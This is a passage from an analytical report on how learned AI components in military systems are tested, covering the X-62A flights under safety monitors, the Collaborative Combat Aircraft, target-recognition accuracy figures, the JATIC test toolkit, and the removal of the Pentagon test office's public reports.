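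The 21 flights are good evidence that a test team can fly a learned policy safely with a proven monitor and an alert pilot as backup, but much weaker evidence that the policy is safe by itself. Even if a single unchanged agent had completed all 21 flights without a takeover, its takeover rate could still be as high as 13% per flight at 95% confidence. The agents kept changing, so the record doesn't support even that limit. DARPA's manager made a similarly limited claim, telling Defense One (2024) that the purpose was to establish a way to show that such agents can be tested safely.

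The tests also left out much of what makes combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper co-written by an Air Force test pilot, noted that the aircraft had no real-world sensors and had not faced contested conditions or uncooperative adversaries.

The paper predicted that later programmes would use operationally equipped F-16s and several agents at once. In 2026 Lockheed Martin tested missile-evasion software on the X-62A, again with pilots who could disengage it (The Aviationist, 2026).

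The monitors are improving too. The command filter in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* kept the X-62A within every limit in 14 test scenarios, flown over five flights with a human pilot at the controls. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related monitor to a neural network, but only in a simulation of the aircraft.

A smaller project shows how testers can distinguish a bad flight policy from bad perception. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), early flights of a learned interceptor went badly, and the team couldn't tell whether the policy or perception was at fault. It switched to a virtual target, which took perception out of the test, and flew six engagements against a stationary target and eight against a moving one. The policy could intercept under these conditions, but it also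 showed a new behaviour, sometimes turning hard after flying through the target to find it again. Every engagement in training had ended at the target, so the policy had never learned what to do afterwards.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside the US Air Force's crewed fighters. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A.

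Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* explains that each aircraft has two layers of software. Flight software keeps it safely in the air, and separate "mission autonomy" software decides how to carry out an order. Collins Aerospace and Shield AI supply competing mission software, which they can update without reopening the safety case for the flight software. In February 2026, a YFQ-44A switched from Shield AI's mission software to Anduril's in mid-flight.

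This division has some of the advantages of run-time assurance, provided the flight software can reject a dangerous command. It doesn't show whether the mission software will choose the right target. It is also unclear which mission functions are learned. Shield AI uses reinforcement learning "where appropriate", and Edwards Air Force Base describes the flights only as semi-autonomous. A successful CCA flight could therefore be evidence about a neural network, hand-written code, or both.

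In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A high-level orders in flight (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). In November, several CCAs flew in formation for the first time and practised long-range air combat using Shield AI's software (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

Each type has also fired an AIM-120, an established radar-guided missile, the YFQ-44A in July and the YFQ-42A in November. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that both shot at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The Air Force's chief of staff said the July missile had locked on and tracked its target, but the service withheld further details, according to TechNews' *進度扳回一城，Anduril YFQ-44A 成功實彈試射 AIM-120* (2026).

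The shots show that the aircraft can carry and release the missile. The software had no real aircraft to identify, so the shots are little help in judging whether it could tell a fighter from an airliner. The sample is also very small, and one successful shot shows only that the failure rate is below 95%, at 95% confidence.

*USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two aircraft of each type flew to Florida in early December for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. The Air Force calls the exercise part of the aircraft's continued validation, but it won't discuss test plans or desired outcomes beforehand and promises only limited details afterwards. Without pass criteria published in advance, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the aircraft passed.

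The Air Force ordered production in June, before the first live shot. It wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and at least 500 by 2032. The U.S. Air Force briefing *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* lists "risk tolerant flight test" among the programme's practices and includes the statement "schedule is sacred". According to the briefing, the programme continued after a mishap.

This approach is defensible because crashing an uncrewed jet on a test range kills no pilot, and early flights expose problems that simulation misses. Officers in the experimental unit compare the software to a student pilot who must master the basics before getting harder tasks. But tolerance for crashes shouldn't extend to misidentified targets, and no public figure shows how often the software misidentifies them.

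### Target recognition and the JATIC toolkit

Performance figures for target recognition are rare. The best-known concern Maven, a Pentagon project that finds objects in images and video for human analysts. In 2024 Bloomberg reported estimates from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, with Maven's rate falling below 30% in snow. These figures are old and Maven has changed since then, but they still show why testers should report results for each condition separately. A commander who relied on the 60% average in snow would have badly overestimated Maven's accuracy. The figures also omit the false-target rate, so nobody can compare them with a limit like the notional munition's.

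The Pentagon had 378 reported uses of AI as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October report by the Government Accountability Office. The uses the auditors examined included target recognition.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office created a toolkit for this kind of testing, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). Its open-source programs work on image classifiers and object detectors. One checks datasets for duplicates, outliers and gaps, a second alters images to simulate effects such as blur or a different camera, and a third runs adversarial attacks. A common interface lets testers swap models and datasets without rewriting the tests.

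For the notional classifier, JATIC could find duplicate buses in the test set and estimate how quickly accuracy falls as images blur. It would not supply independent live presentations or set the acceptable level of error. JATIC's current status is uncertain. The department moved its parent office under the research chief in August 2025, and there is no clear public account of JATIC's current funding or of any weapon passing acceptance tests that used it.

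Using these tools also requires staff. The office's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Defense News' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) had already found that nobody below the Air Force's most senior leaders had the authority to make the necessary changes to AI testing. Testers also struggled to work out which requirements to test against.

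### The test office's disappearing reports

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports each year on major US weapons. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) treats AI mainly as a challenge for the test system. Its introduction calls for ranges, policies and staff that can keep pace with AI and autonomy, and for better ways to imitate enemy systems that use AI. It gives no error rates for learned components.

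The introduction supports designed experiments and combining data from separate tests, and says that simulations need rigorous and continuous accreditation. Combining data is compatible with the office's warning against pooling results into one average, as long as analysts keep track of which test each result came from.

Two of its plans could affect learned components directly. The office intends to overhaul its policies and manuals, which may include the 2024 manual on testing AI. It also wants to reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractors' tests, developmental tests and operational tests. Earlier contact between testers and developers should expose faults while they are cheap to fix. But the 2024 manual relies on an independent dataset that developers never see, and closer cooperation makes it harder to keep that dataset from them.

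On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found that the files were still available on 17 August to anyone who had the addresses, and published its own copies. The Pentagon called the removal a security measure. POGO argues that the removal appears to break federal law, which requires an unclassified annual report and public access to it. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that the reports help get dangerous defects fixed (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

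The office had already lost more than half its staff and cut the number of programmes it oversees from 251 to 152. It is unclear whether the next annual report, which would normally appear in early 2027, will be public. If it isn't, outsiders will depend mostly on announcements from the armed forces and manufacturers, much as they do now for CCAs. Those announcements are good sources for what flew and when, but they seldom include the number of failures.

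### Evidence from other countries

Britain has published rules in JSP 936 and research that includes work on neuron coverage by scientists at its defence laboratory. France's Confiance.ai programme brought Thales, Naval Group and other companies together from 2021 to develop assurance methods for AI in critical systems. Neither country has a well-known public record of accepting a learned component in a weapon.

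In 2025, the German company Helsing and Sweden's Saab let Helsing's AI agent control a Gripen E fighter on three flights, the closest European counterpart to the X-62A flights. A safety pilot was on board, and on the last flight the agent practised long-range combat against a real Gripen. As with the X-62A, the flights are stronger evidence that the trial was well designed than that the agent is reliable.

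Ukraine has the most combat experience. Shield AI's software has flown there on the company's V-Bat drone, according to FlightGlobal. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate in engaging targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. This is a large military benefit, especially where jamming cuts the link to the operator. But the success rate doesn't measure how often a drone picks the wrong vehicle. Crews under fire also can't choose conditions or check every result as testers can.

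*+972 Magazine* reported in 2024 that the Israeli army approved wide use of Lavender, software that marks people as suspected militants, after checking several hundred of its results and finding 90% of them correct. The Israeli military disputes this account and says that it doesn't use AI to identify militants.

Even if the figure is right, it is easy to misread. Suppose a system marks 1,000 people in a population of a million, and 100 of them are civilians. One marked person in ten is then a civilian, even though the system has wrongly marked only about one civilian in 10,000, which sounds far better than the notional munition's limit. A specification for this kind of system needs to limit both rates.

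In March 2023, six months before the X-62A's dogfights, Chinese researchers reportedly flew an AI-controlled aircraft against one controlled by a human on the ground. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defence experts worried about technical obstacles, including poor data and inadequate testing. The articles do not show what the army does before it accepts a weapon, and China publishes no equivalent of the American test reports.

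### Two readings of the record

On the more optimistic reading, current methods are good enough for narrow uses with firm limits. Suppose an operator picks out one vehicle in an area without civilian traffic, and a learned tracker only has to keep the munition pointed at it. Testers can measure how often the tracker loses the vehicle, and a monitor can keep the munition inside the area. The X-62A flights support this view, because the learned agents worked within limits that older, trusted software enforced. Testing can also become faster without getting worse. GAO argued in December 2025 that the Pentagon could improve weapons testing by copying the iterative methods of leading companies.

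On the other reading, armed forces have fielded AI-enabled weapons faster than the evidence justifies. They have used them in combat without publishing error rates, and the US Air Force ordered CCAs before they had fired a missile. The Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI excluded reinforcement learning, although learned agents had first flown the X-62A two years earlier. The office that should check the results now has fewer staff and has made its reports harder to find.

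The optimistic reading seems right for flight control inside a monitored boundary. It is much less convincing for target recognition, where no simple monitor can catch a wrong label and the public figures are few and mostly poor. The best evidence may be classified, but an army could still publish the number of independent trials, the number of false targets and the confidence level without revealing how its seeker works or where it performs badly.

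The narrow uses may also broaden. An army that buys a munition for use in empty desert will be tempted to fire it near a town if the war moves there. The optimistic reading then depends on whether commanders stay within the operating envelope, which no test of the component can establish.
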